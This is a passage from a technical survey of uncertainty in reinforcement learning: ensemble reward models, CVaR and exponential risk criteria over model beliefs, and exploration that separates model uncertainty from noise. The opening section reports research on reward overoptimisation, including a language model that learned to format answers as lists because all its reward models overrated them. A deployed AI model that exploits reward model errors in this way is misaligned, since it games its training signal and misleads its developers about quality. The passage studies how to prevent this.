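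In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and tried two cautious scores, the lowest score in the ensemble and the average minus a multiple of the variance between members. Suppose three reward models score answer A at 8, 8 and 2, and all score answer B at 5.5. A has the higher average, 6, but a variance of 8. With a multiplier of 0.1, subtracting the variance penalty lowers A's score to 5.2, below B's 5.5.

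The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure the "true" quality of each answer. When a program generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the cautious scores almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved true quality by up to 70 per cent. When the developers' usual training method adjusted the language model itself, the cautious scores always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original model prevented it. These findings held when a quarter of the training comparisons had the wrong label.

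Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found clearer limits to ensembles. Reward models that agreed on familiar answers could differ widely on the answers that training produced, and ensembles rely on this disagreement. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members started from separately pretrained networks instead of differing only in the last stage of training. But some errors survived in every version. For example, when the researchers trained for helpfulness, the language model came to format its answers as lists because all the reward models overrated lists.

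Both studies used language models that are small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the gains may not carry over. But some errors survive for a reason that doesn't depend on model size. If each member's error is the sum of a part shared by all members and a part of its own, the variance between members measures only the second part. Suppose all three reward models give a neatly formatted but wrong answer a score of 9. The variance is zero, so the cautious score is still 9, and training moves the language model towards such answers. Adding more members trained on the same comparisons would leave the score unchanged, but new comparisons between well-formatted wrong answers and plain correct ones could reveal the error.

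## Risk measures applied to the belief over models

The penalties in the last section subtract a multiple of the models' disagreement from an average. A designer can instead apply a risk measure, such as CVaR or the exponential criterion, to the agent's belief over models. The result depends on whether the designer averages out the noise before or after applying the measure.

### Three places for one risk measure

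Let $b(m)$ be the agent's belief in model $m$ and $C$ the total cost. The exponential criterion then gives three different objectives:

$$J_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \sum_m b(m)\, e^{\theta\, \mathbb{E}[C \mid m]}$$

$$J_{\text{noise}} = \sum_m b(m)\, \frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C} \mid m\right]$$

$$J_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \sum_m b(m)\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C} \mid m\right]$$

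$J_{\text{model}}$ averages over the noise within each model and penalises only the differences between those averages. It is the exponential case of the smooth ambiguity rule. $J_{\text{noise}}$ computes a risk-adjusted cost under each model and then takes a plain average over the models. $J_{\text{both}}$ pools all the outcomes and penalises their spread, whether it comes from noise or from model uncertainty.

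With $\theta = 0.1$, the two machines score as follows:

| Objective | Coin machine, 1 play | Fixed machine, 1 play | Coin machine, 10 plays | Fixed machine, 10 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J_{\text{model}}$ | 5 | 6.20 | 50 | 93.1 |
| $J_{\text{noise}}$ | 6.20 | 5 | 62.0 | 50 |
| $J_{\text{both}}$ | 6.20 | 6.20 | 62.0 | 93.1 |

$J_{\text{both}}$ is the same for both machines over one play, but higher for the fixed machine over ten. Ten plays of the fixed machine cost either 100 or 0, which gives $10 \log(\tfrac12 e^{10} + \tfrac12) \approx 93.1$. An agent that evaluates the risk of the total cost is therefore more averse to the fixed machine, even if it never separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

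A designer can also set risk aversion separately for each source of uncertainty, by computing the risk-adjusted cost within each model with $\theta_A$ and then combining the results across models with $\theta_E$. Setting $\theta_A = \theta_E$ gives $J_{\text{both}}$. The result approaches $J_{\text{model}}$ as $\theta_A$ goes to zero, and $J_{\text{noise}}$ as $\theta_E$ goes to zero. The two parameters serve the same purpose as $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in Depeweg and colleagues' criterion, but they apply to the total cost.

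### Risk across the models' expected returns

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, optimise $J_{\text{model}}$, written in terms of returns. They argue that it suits applications such as autonomous driving, where they consider the system nearly deterministic and attribute most of the uncertainty to missing information.

They contrast it with an average of utilities over the belief, which they describe as sensitive only to noise. With exponential utility, however, that average ranks policies exactly as $J_{\text{both}}$ does, and it penalises the fixed machine, which has no noise, because a curved utility function penalises any spread in outcomes. To penalise noise alone, the designer has to convert each model's result back into units of cost before averaging over models, as $J_{\text{noise}}$ does.

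Their first algorithm works backwards through the problem and keeps a separate value for every model. Since the agent doesn't know which model is right, the algorithm chooses one action for all the models in each state, the one with the best risk-adjusted value across them.

This procedure is only approximate. Suppose an agent must play the fixed machine once without seeing the cost. It must then either pay 6 or play a second machine with the opposite setting, which is free if the first charges 10 and charges 10 if the first is free. Considered alone, the second machine scores 6.20, so an agent using backward induction pays the 6. But playing both machines always costs 10 in total, while paying the 6 brings the total to 16 or 6, which has a worse score of 12.20. Step-by-step optimisation works for a known model, but here the past cost depends on the unknown model, so a later choice can hedge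 against that cost.

The second algorithm is a policy gradient method, which samples models from the posterior and adjusts the policy's parameters directly. Written in terms of cost, the weight on each model's gradient is proportional to $e^{\theta\, \mathbb{E}[C \mid m]}$, so models under which the policy does badly count for more. Nested sampling biases this objective too. On the coin machine, one roll-out per model would give 6.20 instead of 5, and 25 roll-outs per model would give about 5.05.

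Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also define a Bayesian epistemic CVaR, the average of a policy's expected returns over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the belief. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the epistemic CVaR of the cost is 6.25 for the fixed machine and 5 for the coin machine. The formula selects models by their returns, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the measure as performance under the least likely models. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to "always 10", that model is both the worst and the most likely, and epistemic CVaR is 10 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.9.

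The experiments give little evidence about the value of epistemic risk aversion. In a grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, and only the risk-seeking agents had clearly higher regret. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the agent with the weakest exponential aversion ($-0.001$ in the paper's notation) were overly cautious, while agents with aversion ten and a hundred times as strong behaved like a risk-neutral one, although under the exponential criterion stronger aversion should produce more caution. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis stress that their gradient method needs to be faster and have lower variance, so imperfect optimisation could explain the result.

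### CVaR for an agent that keeps learning

Bad outcomes often require both an unfavourable model and bad luck. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi. Each morning the level of traffic is uncertain, and traffic lights and pedestrians add random delays. A route through the city centre is fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic and red lights coincide.

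Suppose a machine charges 10 if it has a bad setting and a fair coin lands tails, and otherwise charges nothing. The agent believes the setting is bad with probability one half. Epistemic CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 5, the average cost under the bad setting. Applying CVaR to the noise within each setting and then averaging over the settings also gives 5. But the pooled cost is 10 with probability one quarter, so its CVaR is 10.

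Rigter and colleagues optimise this pooled CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, so the agent can weigh the risk of trying something against what it would learn. Suppose the agent has ten plays and chooses each time between the fixed machine and the known alternative that costs 5. Trying the machine first leads to a total cost of 55 or 0, while never trying it costs 50. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the CVaR of trying the machine is about 34, so the agent tries it. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the CVaR is 55, which is more than 50, so the agent avoids the machine and never learns how it is set.

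The worst-model form of CVaR also applies here. Rigter and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can change both the belief and the transition probabilities. The adversary multiplies the probability of model $m$ by $\delta(m)$ and the probability of each transition under that model by a factor $\xi_m$. For every model and every trajectory of $H$ steps, the factors must satisfy

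$$\delta(m)\, \xi_m(s_0, a_0, s_1) \cdots \xi_m(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

One budget therefore covers both kinds of uncertainty. In the example with the setting and the coin, $1/\alpha$ is 4, so the adversary can double both the probability of the bad setting and the probability of tails. This makes a charge of 10 certain.

The policy search is formulated as a turn-based game between the agent and an adversary. The agent chooses an action, the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states, and the next state is sampled from the changed probabilities. The game also tracks a risk level $y$, which starts at $\alpha$. At each turn the adversary can multiply a state's probability by at most $1/y$, and if that state occurs, $y$ is multiplied by the same factor. Once $y$ reaches 1, the adversary can no longer change the probabilities.

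Rigter and colleagues state that the best strategy in this game achieves the best possible CVaR. Their result directly extends the 2015 decomposition by Chow and colleagues. Hau and colleagues later showed that this decomposition can overstate the best value when the policy responds to the adversary's choices. The agent's strategy in this game also depends on $y$, so the same problem appears to apply. It doesn't affect the identity for a fixed policy.

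The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Layers of the tree alternate between the agent, the adversary and chance. The adversary has infinitely many options at each turn, so the program adds them gradually and uses a Gaussian process to predict which new option would hurt the agent most. It runs 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

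The researchers tested the method on two problems. In the first, a gambler starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The probability of winning is unknown but has a prior mean of 10/11. In the second, a car crosses a road network in which the travel times on four types of road have unknown distributions. The table gives the average return over the worst 3 and 20 per cent of 2,000 episodes. In each column, the risk-averse methods optimised the average return at the level shown.

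| Method | Betting, 3% | Betting, 20% | Driving, 3% | Driving, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search against an adversary | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration with the belief | 10.00 | 20.77 | not run | not run |
| Value iteration on the averaged model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Risk-neutral tree search | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

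In the betting game at 3 per cent, the best policy is to hardly bet at all, which leaves the gambler with the original 10. Value iteration on the averaged model lost everything in the worst cases because it treats each round as an independent gamble with the average odds. Under that assumption, the probability of losing the first two bets is $(1/11)^2$, or 0.8 per cent. With the actual prior it is 5 per cent, because a first loss makes bad odds more likely. Using the averaged model is the same mistake as redrawing the fixed machine's setting before every play in a simulation.

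At 20 per cent, the four risk-averse methods performed similarly in the betting game, given standard errors of about 1. Tree search was clearly best only in the driving task at 20 per cent. At 3 per cent in that task, policy gradient did slightly better than tree search, but it took more than ten hours to train, while tree search took about four minutes per episode. Caution also reduced the average return. In the driving task, the risk-neutral method averaged 50.2, while tree search averaged 38.3 at 20 per cent and 29.6 at 3 per cent.

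Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment for each episode from the agent's prior, so the agent's belief was correct by design. The results don't show how much protection remains when the prior is wrong. The method also must compute a posterior at every chance node of the tree, which rules out complex priors and limits it to small problems.

### A risk measure at every step

Planning becomes much easier if the agent applies the risk measure at every step. Lin and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name Bayesian-risk MDP. Their version includes the changing posterior in the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, instead keep the posterior fixed during planning and update it when new data arrive. For a risk measure $\rho$, the best value of a state is then

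$$V(s) = \max_a\, \rho_{m \sim b}\left( r_m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right)$$

The sum averages over the noise within one model, and $\rho$ acts across models, so the agent is averse only to model uncertainty. The equation has a unique solution, and an optimal policy uses the same rule at every step. Wang and Zhou point out that nested policies of this kind are also time-consistent, meaning a policy that is best at the start remains best later. The tradeoff is that the agent plans as if it will learn nothing from its next actions.

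The recursion corresponds to drawing a new model at every step. With CVaR, this doesn't necessarily make the agent overconfident. At $\alpha = 0.8$, step-by-step CVaR assigns 6.25 to each of ten undiscounted plays of the fixed machine. The sum, 62.5, equals the CVaR of the total cost, which is either 100 or 0. If the agent plays two fixed machines once each, with independent settings, step-by-step CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 20, while the CVaR of the total cost is 15. When costs are additive, step-by-step CVaR is therefore accurate if the same unknown determines the cost at every step, and too pessimistic if the unknowns are independent.

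Wang and Zhou first proved that the gap between this value and the true one shrinks to zero as the data grow, at a rate of at least $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of observations at the least-visited state. Their bound is too loose to estimate the gap in practice. With 16 states, a discount factor of 0.8 and $\alpha = 0.5$, it exceeds the largest possible gap until every state has more than a billion observations.

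Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a much sharper result for CVaR. They consider a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states, known rewards and a Dirichlet posterior. For large samples, the average error that a state with $n$ observations adds is

$$-\gamma\, k_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[V(s')]}{n}}, \qquad k_\alpha = \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

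where $V(s')$ is the true value of the next state, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. (Their $\alpha$ is one minus the worst fraction used here.) The recursion then carries these errors back to earlier states. The computed value is therefore below the true value on average, by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The blade adjustment in the earlier example causes an overspeed one time in five. If the values of the two possible next states differ by 1, the standard deviation of the next value is 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $k_\alpha$ is about 1.75, so before discounting, the agent undervalues the adjustment by 0.022 on average after 1,000 trials and by 0.0022 after 100,000. The exponential criterion applied to noise does not reduce its penalty as data accumulates.

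The result concerns an average over possible datasets. Because the local error is approximately normal, the value at a given state is still too high for about 4 per cent of datasets at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 21 per cent at $\alpha = 0.5$. The theorem also assumes that the policy does not depend on the data. A policy found by search is more likely to be overvalued, so its margin can be smaller than the formula implies.

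Wang and Zhou checked the formula in Frozen Lake, a 4-by-4 grid with slippery ice and four holes. As the dataset grew from 10,000 to a million transitions, the distribution of errors over 500 repetitions came closer to the predicted normal distribution. In a separate experiment, the agent learned while acting and didn't know its chance of climbing out of a hole on each attempt. Planning for the worst half, fifth or tenth of the belief gave lower regret than ordinary posterior sampling. The best of the levels tested depended on the chance of escape, which the agent was trying to learn. It was the worst 1 per cent when that chance was 0.1, and the worst 20 per cent when it was 0.6 or 0.8.

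### Quantiles that turn caution into optimism

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces CVaR with a quantile of the posterior. At level $q$, the agent plans with a value chosen so that, under its belief, the true value is lower with probability $q$. The average error has the same form as before, but with $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ in place of $-k_\alpha$. The agent is pessimistic when $q$ is below 0.5, roughly neutral at 0.5 and optimistic above it. In the overspeed example with 1,000 trials, setting $q$ to 0.1 lowers the value by about 0.016 on average, and setting it to 0.9 raises the value by the same amount.

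A learning agent can therefore begin cautiously and become more willing to explore, simply by raising $q$. In planning period $k$, Song and colleagues set the level for each state and action to

$$q_k(s,a) = \max\left\{ 1 - \delta\, r_k(s,a)\, \frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\; \underline{q} \right\}$$

where $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that pair relative to the average, $\delta$ controls the sensitivity, and $\underline{q}$ is the lowest level that the designer allows. With $\delta = 1$, the level for a pair with average visits is about 0.47 in period 100 and 0.90 in period 10,000. A pair with a tenth of the average visits already has a level of 0.95 in period 100. The agent is thus least cautious about the pairs it knows least well. Song and colleagues expect little imbalance early on, when caution matters most, but if some pairs do fall behind early, the schedule removes that caution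 sooner.

### Which risk measures allow dynamic programming

Bayesian-risk MDPs have a simple recursion because their objective is defined by that recursion. A designer may instead want to control the risk of a policy's expected return under a fixed but unknown model. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) ask which risk measures allow a recursion over the ordinary states for this objective. They consider measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the expected return and never rate one policy below another if the first has at least as high an expected return under every model.

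If the model is fixed but unknown, only the worst case and the best case work. If the environment draws a new model at every step, the mean works too. For noise with a known model, the exponential criterion also works.

The proof constructs small problems that force the risk measure to have certain properties. Because a transition scales the value of the next state by its probability and the discount factor, the risk measure must scale in the same way. That excludes the exponential criterion, which more than doubles when the fixed machine's charges double. The risk of a sum of independent quantities must also equal the sum of their risks, because a state can lead to two others with independent unknowns. This excludes CVaR, which gives 15 instead of 20 for the two independent machines. An existing theorem shows that any remaining measure must be a mixture of exponential criteria with different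 values of $\theta$. The scaling requirement leaves only the limits of the exponential criterion (the worst case, the mean and the best case), and a further argument about products rules out mixtures of them.

Benyamine and colleagues give a two-state example in which a recursion that uses the average probability of staying gets even the expected return wrong when the model is fixed. Each step from the first state gives a reward of 1, after which the agent stays there with an unknown probability $X$ or moves to a final state with no reward. If $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.5, the expected return is $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.386$. The recursion gives $4/3 \approx 1.333$ because it ignores the models in which the agent stays for a long time.

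The theorem shows that no recursion over the ordinary states alone works for all problems of this kind. A designer who wants CVaR or another measure can add information to the state, as Rigter and colleagues do, but the computation grows quickly. Nesting the measure at every step keeps the state small, but the result is harder to interpret because at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is no longer the average over the worst tenth of models.

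The designer can also adjust the policy by gradient descent instead of dynamic programming. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, let the designer choose a loss within each model, then apply a coherent risk measure such as CVaR to that loss across the posterior. The loss can itself penalise noise, so the designer can treat model uncertainty and noise separately. For CVaR, the program samples models, finds those with the highest loss and averages their gradients. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges as the numbers of steps and samples grow, but with a fixed dataset it may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal.

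Robust MDPs optimise for the worst case in a set of models, which is tractable if the set lets each state's transition probabilities vary independently of the others. Percentile methods maximise the return that a policy exceeds with a chosen posterior probability, such as 90 per cent. If the agent believes in "always 10" with probability 0.05, a robust method that includes this model gives the fixed machine a cost of 10, and epistemic CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives it a cost of 5. The 90 per cent percentile gives it a cost of 0, because it ignores how bad the worst 10 per cent of cases are. Raising the belief to 0.15 moves the percentile from 0 to 10 but leaves the robust figure unchanged, because the robust method ignores how likely each model in its set is.

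Percentile optimisation is also NP-hard in general, but Song and colleagues show that their recursion gives a lower bound on the percentile return. If the posteriors for the $S$ states are independent, a 90 per cent guarantee requires a quantile level of $1 - 0.9^{1/S}$ at each step, because all the states then meet their quantiles together with probability 0.9. For the 16 squares of Frozen Lake, this level is 0.0066, so the agent has to plan for roughly the worst 1 in 150 models at every square.

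## Exploration that seeks model uncertainty and ignores noise

An agent that can still collect data gains from trying actions for which its models predict different results, because the outcomes show which models are wrong. It learns nothing from an outcome that is random under every model. An exploration method that mistakes this randomness for model uncertainty can waste most of its trials on noise.

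### The noisy television

Curiosity methods reward an agent for surprise, often measured as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. The fixed machine earns the agent 1 bit of surprise on the first play and nothing after that, while the coin machine earns it 1 bit on every play. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that in any random environment, even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the next state, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions. A poor model or a hidden part of the state has the same effect.

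In the 2018 study, a television showing random images in a simulated maze drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. He proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The error never falls on the coin machine, so the reward is zero. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to predict only those features of an observation that the agent can affect. That excludes an ordinary television, but not one whose picture the agent can change with a remote control.

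Random network distillation (2018) uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The same observation always gives the same numbers, so the error shrinks for anything the agent has seen often. This works on the coin machine, which has only two outcomes, but not on a television that never repeats an image. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a maze could switch to a new image of white noise at any time, and random network distillation gave its highest rewards for doing so.

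*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a room with a random signal to a grid world. An agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a single given goal. The first agent's success rate fell by about 11 per cent and the goal-directed agent's by about 8 per cent. Since the goal-directed agent did not linger in the room, part of the loss may come from the extra states that the signal created.

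### Why one bonus fades and the other does not

Suppose a machine charges 10 with an unknown probability and otherwise charges nothing, and the agent starts by treating every probability as equally likely. If half of the first $n$ plays are costly, the variance of the next cost splits into

$$\underbrace{\frac{25}{n+3}}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{25 - \frac{25}{n+3}}_{\text{aleatoric}} = 25$$

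The epistemic part of the variance falls from 8.3 before the first play to 1 after 22 plays and 0.025 after 998. The total stays at 25, because the agent becomes more certain that the machine is a fair coin, which has a variance of 25.

Suppose the agent also has an alternative that always costs 4. Under a strategy called optimism, it scores the machine by subtracting a bonus from the machine's estimated cost, and it picks the option with the lower score. If the bonus is one epistemic standard deviation, the machine's score is $5 - 5/\sqrt{n+3}$. This score reaches 4 after 22 plays, and the agent then switches to the alternative, having lost about 22 compared with using the alternative from the start. If the bonus is one total standard deviation, the machine's score is 0 after any number of plays, so the agent never switches and loses 1 per play on average.

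### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling needs no bonus. The agent draws one value of the unknown probability from its posterior and plays the machine only if that value is below 0.4, which would put the mean cost below 4. The chance of drawing such a value is 40 per cent at the start, about 16 per cent after 22 plays and 2 per cent after 100. An agent that instead draws a possible cost, 10 or 0, plays the machine about half the time forever.

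Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compared these two kinds of sampling. They gave a deep Q-network four ways to estimate uncertainty:

- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and compares the predictions;
- an ensemble of 80 networks;
- a Gaussian process applied to features that a network learns;
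- PostNet, an evidential network that bases its confidence on how common similar states were in training.

The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a simulated spacecraft. Each setting had five training runs. The Gaussian process did not separate noise from model uncertainty. With each of the other three methods, the agent learned substantially faster by sampling from the model uncertainty than by sampling from the noise.

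The advantage persisted when the researchers disturbed the states, actions or dynamics after training, even among agents that had all explored the same way. Better exploration can't explain that result. Sampling from the noise also makes an agent's choices more erratic at test time, which would lower its reward regardless of what it had learned.

Good exploration also did not require an epistemic estimate that falls during training. When the agents explored by taking occasional random actions, only PostNet's estimate fell. The others rose or failed to settle, yet exploring by sampling from the ensemble still gave high rewards. Posterior sampling only needs the networks to eventually agree on which action is best, even if they disagree about its value. An optimistic agent depends more on the size of the estimate, and a bonus that never shrinks causes the same problem as a bonus for noise.

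### Bootstrapped ensembles and random priors

Ian Osband and colleagues made posterior sampling practical for deep networks in 2016 with bootstrapped DQN. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how each member of the ensemble trains on a different random subset of the agent's experience. The agent picks a member at random and follows it for a whole episode. This matters in problems such as Zanger's treasure dive, where the vessel must move right at every step. If the agent picked a new member before each move, its moves could cancel out.

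Until the first successful dive, every recorded reward is zero, so members trained on different subsets of the data may still all learn to predict zero everywhere. In 2018 Osband and colleagues addressed this by adding a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each member. Training adjusts the rest of the member to cancel the random values where there are data, but they remain elsewhere, so the members still disagree about untried routes.

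### Replacing the reward while it is uncertain

Optimism has a weakness of its own. It adds the bonus to an estimated reward that may itself be unreliable. *EUBRL* replaces the sum with a weighted average. If $\bar r$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the epistemic uncertainty and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ its largest value, the agent plans with

$$\tilde r = (1 - P_U)\,\bar r + P_U\,\mathcal{E}, \qquad P_U = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}$$

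Suppose an action's first reward was a lucky 10, and its uncertainty is still 4 out of a possible 5. Adding the two gives 14, while the weighted average gives $0.2 \cdot 10 + 0.8 \cdot 4 = 5.2$. As the agent gathers data, $P_U$ shrinks and the agent relies more on the estimated reward.

The formula can be rewritten as $\bar r + P_U(\mathcal{E} - \bar r)$, so it raises an action's reward only while the uncertainty exceeds the estimate. With an estimate of 2 and an uncertainty of 1, it gives 1.8, which discourages the agent from trying the action. The designer therefore has to scale the uncertainty up relative to the rewards.

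The researchers prove that the regret after $T$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2 A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than such factors, and it dominates once $T$ exceeds $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. For the treasure grid, with 325 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, that takes about seven billion steps. The theorem therefore says little about how fast the agent learns in its first few hundred dives.

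*EUBRL* also proves that the method can fail. When the agent has two actions to choose from, a confidently wrong prior can, with high probability, make it choose the worse one forever, because its uncertainty is too low to make it try the other. The method can also fail when the agent estimates noise and average reward together, because its model uncertainty then depends on how much the observed rewards vary. In a deterministic environment they don't vary, so the estimated uncertainty can vanish too early. The paper's experiments still use a joint prior over noise and average reward because it adapts to different noise levels.

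Two of the tests are standard small problems. Chain has five states and random transitions, and a large reward at the far end. Loop is deterministic, with two circular routes that differ in reward. The table gives the average total reward over 500 runs of 1,000 steps, with standard errors where *EUBRL* reports them:

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3473 ± 16 | 395 ± 0.04 |
| Added bonus from posterior variance (VBRB) | 3465 ± 20 to 50 | not reported |
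| Added bonus from visit counts (MBIE-EB) | 3462 | not reported |
| Unknown actions assumed to be best (RMAX) | 3090 ± 36 | 394 ± 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 3158 ± 31 | 377 ± 1 |
| No exploration bonus | 3078 ± 49 | 233 ± 3.4 |

EUBRL clearly beats posterior sampling and planning without a bonus. But its lead of 8 over the best added bonus on Chain is within the margin of error, so these results do not show that the weighted average is better than a sum.

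A harder test resembles the treasure grid but adds random movements and a noisy decoy. The reward averages 1 at the goal and 0 at the opposite corner, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. A version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in all 20 runs at each grid size. Posterior sampling scaled poorly even without the noise, which the researchers attribute to drawing new models too often. In another task, a long chain with rewards only at its ends, measuring uncertainty by mutual information gave a higher success rate than using variance but took slightly more steps.

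### Noisy observations teach less

The methods so far ignore noise once they have separated it out. That is right when there is nothing to learn, as with the coin machine, but noise also determines how much an agent learns from each observation. Suppose the agent's belief about an action's mean reward is normal with variance $\sigma_E^2$, and each observation has normal noise with variance $\sigma_A^2$. One observation reduces the epistemic variance to $\sigma_E^2\sigma_A^2/(\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2)$, and the entropy of the belief falls by

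$$I = \frac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_A^2}\right)$$

This drop is the mutual information from the entropy split, also called the information gain. If two actions both have an epistemic variance of 1 but have noise variances of 0.25 and 25, one trial of the quieter action reduces its epistemic variance to 0.2, while the noisier action needs a hundred trials to reach the same value. The first trial gains 0.80 nats of information for the quieter action and 0.02 for the noisier one. A bonus based only on epistemic variance would be the same for both actions.

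Information-directed sampling weighs this gain against its cost. The agent chooses the action with the lowest ratio

$$\frac{\Delta(a)^2}{I(a)}$$

where $\Delta(a)$ is the reward that it expects to lose by taking action $a$ instead of the best one. If the quieter action has an expected loss of 1 and the noisier one a loss of 0.5, the ratios are about 1.2 and 13. The agent tries the quieter action, although an optimistic agent would prefer the noisier one for its higher estimated reward.

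Nikolay Nikolov and colleagues brought this rule to deep reinforcement learning in 2019. They used a bootstrapped ensemble to estimate the epistemic variance and the expected loss, and a learned distribution of returns to estimate the noise. Their agent needs separate estimates of the epistemic variance and the noise because it divides the first by the second instead of discarding the noise.

### Choosing which memories to replay

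Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use the same information gain to decide what an agent should relearn from. Many agents store past transitions in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. Prioritised replay selects transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often, on the assumption that the agent has most to learn from them. But the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\text{error in the estimated mean})^2 + \text{noise variance}$$

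An agent that correctly values the coin machine at 5 is still off by 5 on every play, so it keeps replaying those plays.

UPER uses an ensemble of networks that each predict the quantiles of the return. It measures noise as Clements and colleagues do, but its epistemic estimate is the disagreement between networks plus the squared distance between their average prediction and the training target. The added distance matters when all the networks agree on a wrong value. The priority is the information gain, computed from the ratio of the epistemic estimate to the noise estimate.

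The extra term brings some noise back in. On the coin machine, suppose every network correctly predicts 0 and 10 with equal probability. The networks agree, but the target is always 5 away from the average prediction, so the "epistemic" estimate is 25. The noise estimate is also 25, and the priority is $\tfrac12 \log 2 \approx 0.35$ instead of zero. Doubling the charges leaves the priority at 0.35, because both estimates quadruple and their ratio stays the same. Without the division, the priority would rise from 25 to 100.

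This may help explain why prioritising by the epistemic estimate alone worked poorly in their tests. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give a different reason, that the size of an uncertainty doesn't indicate how easily more data can reduce it. Both are reasons to divide the epistemic estimate by the noise.

The first test of UPER used five actions with the same average reward of 2 and noise that increased from one action to the next. Ordinary prioritised replay replayed the noisiest action too often and gave the least accurate estimates. Prioritising rarely replayed actions did better, and UPER did better still, coming close to an ideal rule that used the true error of each estimate. In a grid world with noisy rewards near the start and a large certain reward at the end, ordinary prioritised replay concentrated on the noisy squares, while UPER favoured the later part of the route.

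The main test covered 57 Atari games, with an ensemble of ten and three runs per game. UPER had the highest median score throughout training. An otherwise identical ensemble did worse when it chose transitions by temporal-difference error, by epistemic uncertainty alone or at random, so the gain did not come from the ensemble itself. However, the researchers tuned UPER's learning rate and prioritisation strength on five of the games and reused those settings for the other versions, which might have done better with different ones. Five further comparisons used a different distributional method, in games where ordinary prioritisation was known to help little or do harm. UPER was better in four and similar in one.

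### The dispute over adding the two parts

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, object to estimating model uncertainty and noise separately and combining them in a weighted sum. Model uncertainty shrinks during training but noise does not, so noise eventually makes up most of the sum. In the example with an unknown probability, noise accounts for two thirds of the variance before the first play and over 99 per cent after 98 plays. An agent that seeks a high sum therefore ends up seeking noise. They call this excessive risk-taking and blame it for unstable learning. They also criticise agents that seek model uncertainty alone, because such agents cannot recognise dangerously random situations.

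Their alternative is to learn one distribution of returns whose parameters are themselves uncertain. The distribution is a mixture of five normal curves. Ten weighted points represent the belief about each curve's parameters, and summary statistics of those points feed into the network that predicts the return. The agent then takes the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - \operatorname{Var}(Z)$$

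where $Z$ is the return under this combined distribution.

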